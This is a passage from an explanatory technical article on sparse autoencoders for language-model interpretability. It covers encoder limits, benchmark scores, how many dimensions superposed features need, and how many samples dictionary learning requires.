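Doubling W would correct the second row but make the first wrong. If half of the inputs had one feature, half had two, and training could only rescale W, multiplying W by 1.2 would minimize the squared error. Both rows would then be wrong, with a value of 1.2 for a lone feature and 0.6 for each feature in a pair.

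Untying the encoder or adding a constant doesn't fix this either. Latent 1 should equal 1 for a1, a1 + a2 and a1 + a3. Its score is w·x + c, and the score can't change when a2 or a3 is added, so w must have a zero inner product with both. In a plane, only w = 0 satisfies this, but then the latent equals 1 for every input, including a text that only mentions a dog. TopK and JumpReLU have the same problem because they pass the surviving scores through unchanged.

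### What is lost by encoding in one step

Solving the sparse coding problem separately for x gets the right answer. A standard method starts with a code of zero and updates it repeatedly. Each pass rebuilds x from the current code, computes the inner product of each atom with the remaining error, adds these to the code, and sets negative entries to zero. The full method also subtracts a small penalty on each pass. For x = a1 + a2, the first pass gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is all the tied encoder computes. This code reconstructs only half of x, so the second pass adds 0.25 to each active entry and gives (0.75, 0.75, 0). The third gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and the code approaches (1, 1, 0).

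Amortised inference replaces a separate calculation for each input with one learned formula, and the resulting loss in quality is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation vector. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder with one linear step and a ReLU can't do this in general. If there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, some codes will be wrong, even where a better method could recover all of them. Their proof generalises the argument about latent 1. Getting every pair right would require the scores to vary independently in as many directions as there are features.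 But the scores are linear functions of x, so they can't vary in more directions than x has dimensions.

The theorem concerns only the exact recovery of every possible code by encoders with a single linear step. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier results showing that a simple encoder can still be nearly right on typical inputs.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, call the missing ability "explaining away". Wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence of rain, and because rain would explain the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the roof is not direct evidence about it. Similarly, how strongly x supports one feature depends on which overlapping features are present. A single projection of x can't fully capture this dependence, but repeated passes can.

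One reason to keep the encoder weak anyway is that a powerful one might extract structure that is present in the activations but that the network never uses. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) raises a similar worry about K-SVD. O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction is too strict, since the activations are the product of many layers of computation. They trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 activations and had a language model describe 500 latents from each. The descriptions of latents from an encoder with one hidden layer had a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. Solving for each code iteratively also scored about 0.6, although they say they hadn't tuned that method well. The hidden-layer encoder's higher score weakens the claim that interpretable latents require a simple encoder, but it doesn't show whether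 GPT-2 uses those latents.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that an SAE's dictionary limited its performance more than its encoder did. They used artificial data, where the true features are known, and tested the methods on combinations of features that were absent from training. An iterative solver given the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features. With the dictionary that an SAE had learned, the same solver did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of the SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no encoder can make up for.

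A bad encoder could still be why the atoms are wrong because, as Vafaii and colleagues observe, the codes shape the dictionary during training. Swapping the encoder afterwards wouldn't reveal this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' own results fit this explanation at small scale. When they used the iterative solver throughout training, it learned good dictionaries for up to about 500 features, but it also failed with 5,000. Better encoding during training therefore seems to help, but isn't sufficient.

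The benefit is less clear on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B. Codes from iterative training beat TopK codes on all eight, but by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Vafaii and colleagues report a larger gain from BeFOND, a method with no encoder. With about 524,000 latents, it matched a set of published JumpReLU SAEs on one test after about 6 million training tokens, while the SAEs used 8 billion. BeFOND also changes how the atoms are updated to speed up learning of rare features, so the gain can't be attributed to better encoding alone.

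### Labelling the latents

A trained SAE's latents are numbered but unlabelled. Researchers label them much as they label neurons. A language model writes a description of each latent, and a second run uses the description to predict which new passages activate that latent. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions. O'Neill and colleagues also showed the describing model which output words each atom makes more or less likely, so that the label could reflect the latent's effect on the output as well as what activates it.

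Overly broad labels are a problem for neurons, and even more so for latents in large dictionaries, which tend to be specific. Gao and colleagues therefore measured both precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall, the share of real activations that the description predicts. Measuring precision with language models would have taken too much compute at this scale, so they used simple word patterns as descriptions. One latent's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, which could mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that a word pattern can't express it.

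### Scoring a dictionary

Researchers have no list of the network's true features, so they use indirect scores to judge a dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard benchmark, combines eight tests. The table lists them with two basic measurements.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | Squared reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the average vector |
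| Active latents per token (L0) | How sparse the codes are |
| Loss recovered (SAEBench) | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Description score (SAEBench) | How well a written description predicts when a latent fires |
| Sparse probing (SAEBench) | How well one latent, or a few, can detect a concept that people have labelled |
| Absorption (SAEBench) | How often a general latent fails to fire because more specific latents have taken over part of its job |
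| RAVEL (SAEBench) | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing and leave related facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SAEBench) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it should judge profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (SAEBench) | Whether deleting the latents for one concept spares the detection of others |
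| Unlearning (SAEBench) | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject and preserves the rest |

In a typical RAVEL test, an experimenter copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. But setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores high. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

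Good reconstruction from few latents isn't enough either. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own atom and reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token, but we would learn nothing from it.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the rankings depend on the test. With fewer than 100 active latents per token, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best and the original ReLU design worst. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed them less well than TopK and BatchTopK, but at the usual sparsity levels they came first on five of the eight tests, including sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL. Widening the dictionary improved reconstruction and description scores for every design, but for most designs it worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations. No sparsity level was best for everything, and Karvonen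 and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents per token as a compromise.

These rankings are tentative. Sparse probing scores barely differ between designs, and tests based on labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of the latents. Most of the comparisons come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the relevant concepts too weakly for the test to work.

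Valentin and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare K-SVD, the classical method, with SAEs. They rewrote K-SVD to process vectors in batches and update many atoms in parallel, which cut the running time from an estimated 30 days to about eight minutes. On six SAEBench tests, the resulting dictionaries did better than the original ReLU SAEs on nearly every measure except description scores, and about as well as the newer designs overall. The dictionaries contained many near-duplicate atoms, which Valentin and colleagues suspect lowered the description scores. Adding Matryoshka groups reduced the duplication and improved those scores.

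Scale is therefore no longer a decisive reason to prefer SAEs, at least for dictionaries of this size, though K-SVD is still more complicated to implement. Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible result. But they may also score alike because both learn the wrong atoms. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs and iterative training on artificial data with 5,000 features, the two scored about the same, and both had failed to find the right atoms.

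## How many dimensions does a network need to hold its features?

A layer can store far more features than it has dimensions. The difficulty is reading them back, so the number of dimensions it needs depends on the decoder as well as the features. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. For m = 1,000,000 and k = 50, estimates of the required d for two reasonable decoders differ by a factor of 70. A network that also computes new features from the stored ones needs even more dimensions.

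### Directions that barely overlap

If a decoder reads each feature along its own direction, as in the three-feature example, every other active feature adds interference. The amount is that feature's strength times its overlap with the feature being read, where overlap is the inner product of their directions.

If m is larger than d, the overlaps can't all be zero. Shi and colleagues give the classical result that the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of features, are at least m(m − d)/d. For three features in two dimensions the minimum is 1.5, which the French, dog and date arrows reach exactly.

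In high dimensions, the overlaps can be small even when there are very many directions. If every coordinate of every direction is randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for the 2,304-dimensional activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the standard bound that two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). A set of m directions has about m²/2 pairs, so if m²·exp(−dμ²/2) is below 1, some set of m directions has no overlap above μ. With 2,304 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.2, this allows about ten billion directions, and doubling d squares that number.

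However, small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that a decoder can recover a sum of many directions, because small interferences can add up. The restricted isometry property is a condition on the sums themselves. A dictionary D has this property at level s, with constant δ, if every code z with at most s nonzero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

In other words, D roughly preserves the length of every code that is sparse enough. The useful level is s = 2k, because two different codes with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries. When δ is below 1, D can't map their difference to zero, so the two codes can't produce the same activation vector. The three arrows lack the property at s = 3 because D maps the code (1, 1, 1) to zero.

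### Decoding by search

Compressed sensing, where D is known, shows how few dimensions can be enough. Basis pursuit, a standard decoder, picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce x exactly. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a theorem by Candès that basis pursuit recovers the correct code, and tolerates a little noise, if δ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41) at level 2k. Suitable random dictionaries meet such conditions when d is of order k·log(m/k). For m = 1,000,000 and k = 50, that is about 500 dimensions, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constant factor.

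The formula is close to the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of m. The required dimension therefore grows roughly with the information needed to specify which features are active, which is why the total number of features affects it so little.

An even shorter code is possible if features don't have to be directions. A list of 50 index numbers and 50 strengths would take only 100 numbers. But Vompa points out that such a code is brittle, because a slight error in an index number would indicate a different feature. With a sum of directions, the same kind of error only changes the strengths slightly.

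The guarantee for basis pursuit assumes a known dictionary with the right property. Shi and colleagues caution that this guarantee doesn't apply to a trained network unless someone shows that the network's feature directions also have the property.

### Decoding with one fixed probe per feature

The next layer of a network starts by computing inner products and can't search for the best code. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions are enough if each feature has one fixed probe vector, whose inner product with x must give the feature's strength to within an error ε. The probes must work for every code with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1.

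The proof that order k²·log m dimensions are enough uses the random directions described above, with each direction as its own probe. The error is at most the sum of k overlaps, so if every overlap is below ε/k, the error is below ε even when all the interference has the same sign. Setting μ = ε/k in the bound on random directions gives d of order k²·log m/ε².

It is harder to prove that no cleverer choice of directions and probes could do much better. The argument has four steps:

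1. Put the inner product of every probe with every feature direction into an m × m matrix. The diagonal entries are close to 1, because each probe must detect its own feature. The rank of the matrix is at most d, because all the vectors have d coordinates.
2. A theorem by Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature shifts the other's probe by more than ε/k.
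3. Draw a graph with a line between every such pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of this size contains one. There are so many that at least one probe has 2k features interfering with it by more than ε/k.
4. At least k of those features push the probe in the same direction. When exactly those k are active, the reading is off by more than ε.

So d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), which is nearly quadratic in k. Basis pursuit requires d to grow only linearly in k.

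If we again drop constants, then with a million features and 50 active, fixed probes need at least about 6,300 dimensions, and about 35,000 are enough. Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions are more than basis pursuit needs but too few for fixed probes. These figures are rough. With ε = 0.5, the constants in the proof raise the 35,000 to about 550,000, more than half the number of features, so the formulas are a better guide to how the requirement grows than to its size. At these values, the lower bound for graded strengths also applies only if the tolerated error is above 0.79. Garg and colleagues prove a second version, for features that are either present or absent, that doesn't have this restriction at these values.

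That second version also covers probes that add a constant and apply a ReLU, as the encoder of an ordinary SAE does. A ReLU can set low scores to zero, but it can't reverse the order of two scores. If a text without the feature scores higher than a text with it, no cut-off will pick out only the text with the feature.

The probe for a feature doesn't have to point in the same direction as the feature. For example, if "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions, the probe for "cat" can be perpendicular to the "happy" direction and still respond to "cat". So an SAE's encoder row, which reads a feature, can differ from its decoder atom, which writes the feature, without either being wrong. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all feature directions nearly coincide, each is almost perpendicular to its own probe, and the probes still work. This requires long vectors and is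 impossible if all directions and probes have lengths close to one.

### Why a typical text is easier than the worst case

The requirement is quadratic because the probes must work for every possible combination of active features. With random directions in d dimensions, each of the k active features shifts a given probe up or down by about 1/√d. These shifts mostly cancel, so their total is typically about √(k/d), or 0.15 for 50 active features in 2,304 dimensions. In the worst case, the active features are the 50, out of a million, that overlap most with the probe. Their combined interference would be about 4.3, much larger than a true strength of 1. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) shows that interference grows in proportion to k, instead of √k, when an adversary who knows the dictionary can choose the active features.

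Even a typical interference of 0.15 matters when there are a million probes, because some readings will be unusually large. If every active feature has strength 1 and the decoder counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, then in 2,304 dimensions it would count roughly 340 absent features as present, along with the 50 real ones. A cut-off of 0.7 gives only about one false alarm and one miss per text.

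Li and colleagues work out when such a decoder gets every feature right for a random set of k active features, with probability approaching 1 as k and m grow. The threshold is k(√(2·log k) + √(2·log(m − k)))² dimensions, or about 3,240 in the running example. Refining the formula for finite sizes lowers this to about 2,320. On these assumptions, Gemma-2-2B's layer would be about wide enough to read a million features with fixed probes, although k = 50 is an illustrative value, not a measured one.

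| Decoder | Active features it must handle | Dimensions for m = 1,000,000, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Any 50 | about 500 are enough (constant dropped) |
| Fixed probes | Any 50 | about 6,300 are necessary and 35,000 enough (constants dropped) |
| Fixed probes | A random 50 | about 2,300–3,200 (Li and colleagues, constants included) |

Vompa reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. For any one set of k active features, on the order of k·log m dimensions are enough for fixed probes to work with high probability over the random choice of directions. The worst case requires more dimensions because a single dictionary must handle all possible sets at once.

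Real features are neither random nor independent. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Their interference then helps the decoder because each feature is evidence for the other, but it could cause errors on a text about Christmas in July.

There is some evidence that interference affects real language models in the way we would expect if feature directions were random. Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so Liu and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, argue that a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/d when superposition is strong. In open language models, they found that the loss falls as d to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. This is only indirect evidence, because other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

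It is also unclear how much a search-like decoder helps on real activations. Vompa compared a one-step TopK SAE with encoders that refine the code over several passes. In an image model, refinement raised the share of variance explained from 70% to about 76%. In Qwen3-4B, every method explained about 99.9% of the variance, so how much the reconstructions raised the model's loss is more informative. The one-step encoder raised the loss by 0.10. An encoder that adds one atom at a time raised it by 0.04, but one that revises all its coefficients together over 16 passes raised it by 0.13, so iteration does not always help.

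### Computing takes more room than storing

Besides keeping its features distinguishable, a network has to compute new ones, such as "French text that mentions a dog" from "French" and "dog". Adler and Shavit (2024) study this problem in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* for features that are either present or absent. The network must output m new features, each the AND of two old ones, with both old and new features in superposition.

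The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of m ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to tell the lists apart. The m outputs alone can be ordered in m! ways, so the weights need at least about m·log m bits. Allowing the network to be wrong on any fixed share below half of the test inputs changes this bound by at most a constant factor.

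If each weight holds a constant number of bits, the network needs at least order m·log m weights. A fixed number of square layers with n neurons each has order n² weights, so n must be at least of order √(m·log m). For a million new features, that is about 14 million weights and 3,700 neurons, ignoring constant factors. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features of this kind, while the number they can store grows exponentially with n.

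Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with order √m·log m neurons. In the simplest case, it works as follows:

- Each AND gets its own small, random set of neurons, and both of its inputs send a signal of 1 to that set.
- Every neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it stays at zero unless both inputs are present.
- The network averages over the set to dilute interference from other ANDs that share some of its neurons, and then removes what is left with a threshold.

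The construction assumes that at most two input features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the required network size by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log m, so the construction is useless for k = 50. The lower bound does not show whether a better construction exists for denser inputs.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a different task, computing the AND of every pair of m features. Each neuron in their network receives input from a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a pair, a decoder averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive input from both features. Other active features cause some false firing, but this mostly averages out when few features are active. One such layer needs about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors build up over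 many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that correct errors. The required width is then about m^(2/3), or 10,000 neurons for a million features.

This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, even though a million features have about 500 billion pairs. Shi and colleagues explain that "every pair" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which of many possible tasks the network should perform. The logarithmic factors are also large. Even in an easier version of the problem, where each input feature has its own coordinate, the width grows as the eighth power of log m, which comes to about 25 billion neurons for a million features.

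Hänni and colleagues also prove that, for every AND, some linear probe can read it from a wide enough layer with random weights. A successful probe for "French and dog" therefore doesn't show that training produced this feature or that any later layer uses it. They think the same caution applies to features found by SAEs.

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In an early experiment by Braun and colleagues, a small network seemed to learn to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, later work traced this apparent success to an unintended linear component in the task, and the success disappeared when the experimenters removed that component. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a cleaner case. When training minimised the squared error, the network learned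 half of the functions perfectly and did not learn the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which gives much more weight to large errors, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but in this task it depended on the loss, and the standard loss for language models is different from both of these.

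### How wide should the learned dictionary be?

A layer's width is a poor guide to how many features it stores, because the number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm. If on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough and k is 50, a layer with 2,304 dimensions would have room for about 5 × 10²¹ features.

The dependence on m disappears if the decoder may make occasional mistakes. In *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026) study how many bits an encoder must store so that a decoder can later answer any one question from a known list. If each question is whether a particular feature is active, and each answer may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, their theorem implies that order k·log(1/ε) bits are enough, however many features there are. This is because at most k/ε features can be active on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and the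 decoder can always answer "absent" for the rest.

Researchers therefore can't calculate the right width for a dictionary from the size of the layer, so they choose it based on experiments and their budget. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models, has widths from about 16,000 to about 1 million.

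Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of active latents, the error falls approximately as a power of the width, towards a floor above zero. With more active latents, the error falls faster and the floor is lower. Larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. These scaling laws help researchers predict how much a larger dictionary would reduce the error, but they don't establish how many features the model has.

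If many features are rare, each increase in the dictionary's width captures a few more of them, and the error falls more and more slowly, with no obvious point at which the dictionary has an atom for every feature. The error could also level off for reasons unrelated to the number of features, such as noise or structure that isn't sparse.

The number of latents is not a reliable count of features either. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet ever fired. Adler and Shavit describe these as about twelve million interpretable features, and quote the Anthropic researchers on how complete the set was: "We think it's quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short." The true number could well be larger, since a dictionary that is too narrow has to leave features out or merge them. But some of the 12 million latents could also be fragments of the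 same feature.

Splitting a circular feature, like the days of the week, into fragments can improve the reconstruction. Suppose the activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and the dictionary reconstructs each vector from a single atom. With ten evenly spaced atoms, the reconstruction misses about 3.2% of the squared length. With 20 atoms it misses 0.8%, and each further doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. The error follows a smooth power law as the dictionary grows, even though there is only one circle to find.

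## How many samples does it take to recover a dictionary?

A sample is the activation vector for one token. Samples are plentiful but take compute to generate. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that generating activations with the language model Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training their autoencoder on them.

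For a dictionary of 100 atoms, theorems give answers ranging from a few hundred samples to more than 30 million. The theorems differ in their assumptions and in what they prove. Some establish when the samples contain enough information to identify a single dictionary, regardless of how long it would take to find. Others concern algorithms that finish in a reasonable time.

### When the samples determine the dictionary

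*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gave the first guarantee for noiseless samples that are each an exact sum of at most k out of m atoms. If k is small enough, the samples determine the dictionary once there are k + 1 of them, in general position, for every combination of k atoms. That makes (k + 1)·C(m, k) samples, where C(m, k) is the number of combinations. With 100 atoms and three active at a time, there are 161,700 combinations, so the total is 646,800 samples.

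The k + 1 requirement comes from geometry. When k = 3, all samples that use the same three atoms lie in one three-dimensional subspace. Any three linearly independent vectors span such a subspace, so an analyst can't tell from three samples whether they share their atoms. A fourth sample is very unlikely to lie in the same subspace unless all four do. An analyst who has found all the subspaces can then identify each atom as the line where the subspaces containing it meet.

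The number of combinations makes this guarantee useless at the scale of a language model. For 16,384 atoms with 80 active, a typical size for an SAE, it requires about 10²²⁰ samples.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the guarantee to noisy samples and proves that the error in the atoms grows only in proportion to the noise. Its bound is m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m, or about 32 million samples in the small example. This is higher than the earlier bound, but the samples have to cover only m well-chosen combinations, not all of them. The theorem also allows for a dictionary that is somewhat too wide, which matters because nobody knows the true m. In the small example, an analyst who fits 110 atoms to data made from 100 will find at least 80 of the true ones. The guarantee weakens as the width grows and disappears at 150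 atoms.

These bounds have to hold even for awkwardly chosen codes. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) showed in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that random codes need fewer samples. Their model assumes no noise, a dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions, and features that are each active independently with the same probability. On the order of m·log m samples then determine the dictionary with high probability. For 100 atoms that is about 460 samples, using natural logarithms and ignoring the constant factor.

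The proof takes the dot product of each sample with the same probe vector, giving a list with one number per sample. If the probe responds to a single feature, the list is zero wherever that feature is absent. If it responds to two, the list is nonzero wherever either is present, so the sparsest lists come from probes that respond to only one feature. This argument fails in superposition. With more features than dimensions, a probe generally can't be perpendicular to all but one of them, so interference from other features makes entries nonzero even where the target feature is absent.

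When only a few features are active at a time, no method could manage with many fewer than m·log m samples, because an atom that never appears in the data is impossible to recover. When many features are active in each sample, every atom appears often and the limit is lower. Each sample supplies d numbers, where d is the number of dimensions, but adds k unknown strengths, one for each active feature. That leaves d − k numbers for learning the dictionary's d·m unknown entries, which suggests that about m·d/(d − k) samples should be enough.

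*Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2013) derives this same formula for an ideal learner, which knows how the atoms and strengths were generated and has unlimited computing power. The formula requires only that k be smaller than d. For 16,384 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 active, it gives about 17,000 samples, or roughly one per atom. Sakata and Kabashima used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and their result describes very large dictionaries in which a fixed share of the features is active. Their earlier paper, *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning* (2012), found that a learner that minimises squared error also needs a number of samples proportional to m, if few enough features are active and negligible errors are acceptable.

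### What an efficient algorithm needs

Searching directly for the sparsest list is computationally hard. Spielman and colleagues therefore replaced the number of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values, much as the original SAE loss does. This turns the search into a linear program, which computers solve quickly. To rule out an all-zero probe, the program fixes the probe's reading on one sample, or on the sum of two, at 1. Repeating this with different samples gives different features.

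Spielman and colleagues proved that the algorithm, called ER-SpUD, recovers the whole dictionary from on the order of m²·log² m samples, as long as at most about √m features are active at once. They conjectured that m·log m samples would be enough. Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, showed that this conjecture fails for the original version, which pairs up samples at random and can need about m^1.99 samples to have even a small chance of success. They also showed that order m·log m samples are enough if the algorithm tries every pair. Adamczak (2016), in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*, gave a more elementary proof of the same bound for a version of the algorithm.

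| Result | What it establishes | Samples for 100 atoms, 3 active |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | The samples determine the dictionary (any codes, no noise) | 646,800 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | The samples determine the dictionary, up to an error proportional to the noise | 32,340,100 |
| Spielman and colleagues | The samples determine the dictionary (random codes, 100 dimensions, no noise) | about 460 (constant dropped) |
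| Spielman and colleagues | The original ER-SpUD finds it | about 212,000 (constant dropped) |
| Błasiok and Nelson | The modified ER-SpUD finds it | about 460 (constant dropped) |

In this model, an efficient algorithm needs hardly more data than the minimum any method would need, but it does need sparser codes. The samples determine the dictionary even when a fixed fraction of all features is active, whereas ER-SpUD fails well before codes become that dense. Błasiok and Nelson describe a later algorithm that handles the denser codes, but its proven sample requirement grows roughly as m⁹, which is about 10¹⁸ samples for m = 100 atoms.

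Sakata and Kabashima's calculation has a similar gap. With half as many dimensions as atoms and 20% of the features active, the ideal learner needs 1.67 samples per atom. Belief propagation, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimates of the atoms and codes from each other, would probably need 3.84. With more than about 32% of the features active, it would probably get stuck however many samples per atom it had, while the ideal learner could succeed with up to 50% active.

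ER-SpUD doesn't apply to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, which are the ones that matter for superposition. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gave an efficient algorithm for these, provided that the atoms are nearly perpendicular. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of every pair of samples. If two samples have no atom in common, it is close to zero, so a large value indicates a shared atom.
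2. Link the pairs with large inner products, and find the groups of samples that all share one atom. A sample with k active atoms belongs to k groups.
3. In each group, find the direction along which the samples vary most. This is approximately the shared atom, and further updates refine it.

The first step works only if k, the number of active features, is at most about √d/(μ·log d), where μ/√d is the largest overlap between two atoms. In 2,304 dimensions, with μ = 1 and the constant dropped, the limit is about six, far fewer than the 50 to 150 typical in SAEs. Even with six active features, learning 16,384 atoms would take on the order of 78 million samples, and the running time grows with the square of the number of samples.

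The theorem also requires that any three features occur together at most a constant factor more often than chance would predict. If two features each appear in one text in 10,000 and always appear together, they coincide 10,000 times as often as chance would predict. Such pairs are common in language. Arora, Ge and Moitra have a second theorem with looser conditions on coincidence, but it allows even fewer active features.

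No theorem among these covers SAE training on real activations.

### Rare features

Most of these results assume that all features are about equally common. Even then, the last few atoms take disproportionately many samples to observe. If each sample contains one of m equally likely atoms, half of the atoms appear within about 0.7m samples, but the last missing atom takes another m samples on average. The factor log m comes from these long waits for the remaining atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi show that an analyst needs at least (N − 1)·log(19N) samples to have a 95% chance that each of N atoms receives at least one. For the 16 million latents of the largest GPT-4 SAE, that would be about 310 million samples. The calculation allows only one active atom per sample, and having more would lower the number.

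Real features differ enormously in frequency, and the rarest ones determine how much data is needed. A feature that appears once in ten million tokens has a 61% chance of not appearing at all in 5 million tokens. In 500 million tokens it appears about 50 times. Suppose a method needs 1,000 examples to learn a feature well. It would then need ten billion tokens to learn this one. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used would contain about 4,000 examples.

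Feature frequencies may follow a pattern like that of words in a language, where the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the r-th most common feature appears once every r tokens, then 5 million tokens contain at least 1,000 examples of each of the 5,000 most common features, and 500 million tokens contain at least 1,000 of each of the 500,000 most common. Doubling the data doubles the number of features with enough examples. An analyst who already knows which rare feature she wants can train on text where it is common, but this doesn't help with features that nobody has thought of.

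When a dictionary splits a feature into several atoms, each atom is active less often than the feature itself. For example, if a dictionary covers the circle of weekdays with 16 atoms and uses one at a time, each atom gets a fraction of the weekday examples. To avoid this, Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE, which replaces single atoms with small groups of atoms. For each input, it keeps the few groups with the strongest response and lets every atom within them take any value, so one group can represent the whole circle.

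The number of atoms and samples needed for a single feature in isolation grows quickly with the feature's dimension. Sixteen atoms are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle to within 10% of its length, and the paper's formula gives a minimum of 86 samples for each atom to receive one. For a six-dimensional feature, the same accuracy takes on the order of 100,000 atoms and 1.4 million samples.

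Dalili and Mahdavi prove that 128·q²·log(2d/δ)/ε² samples are enough to estimate the feature's subspace directly, where q is the dimension of the subspace, d the dimension of the space containing it, ε the relative error and δ the probability of failure. For a circle in Mistral-7B (q = 2, d = 4,096), with a 10% error and a 95% chance of success, this is about 615,000 samples. The number grows only as the square of q, so for features of high enough dimension it is lower than the number a split dictionary would need.

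The bound is extremely loose in the setting where they prove it. Without noise or other features, two samples that aren't parallel determine the plane of a circle. The bound therefore doesn't indicate how many real activations are needed to recover a subspace. Their experiments don't settle this either, because in the main comparison on GPT-2 they trained all the SAEs on the same 300 million tokens. In that comparison, the subspace-aware SAE had less absorption than the best standard design (8.7% against 21.4% on one measure) but slightly lower loss recovered (98.7% against 99.6–99.7%).

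### How much data do real SAEs need?

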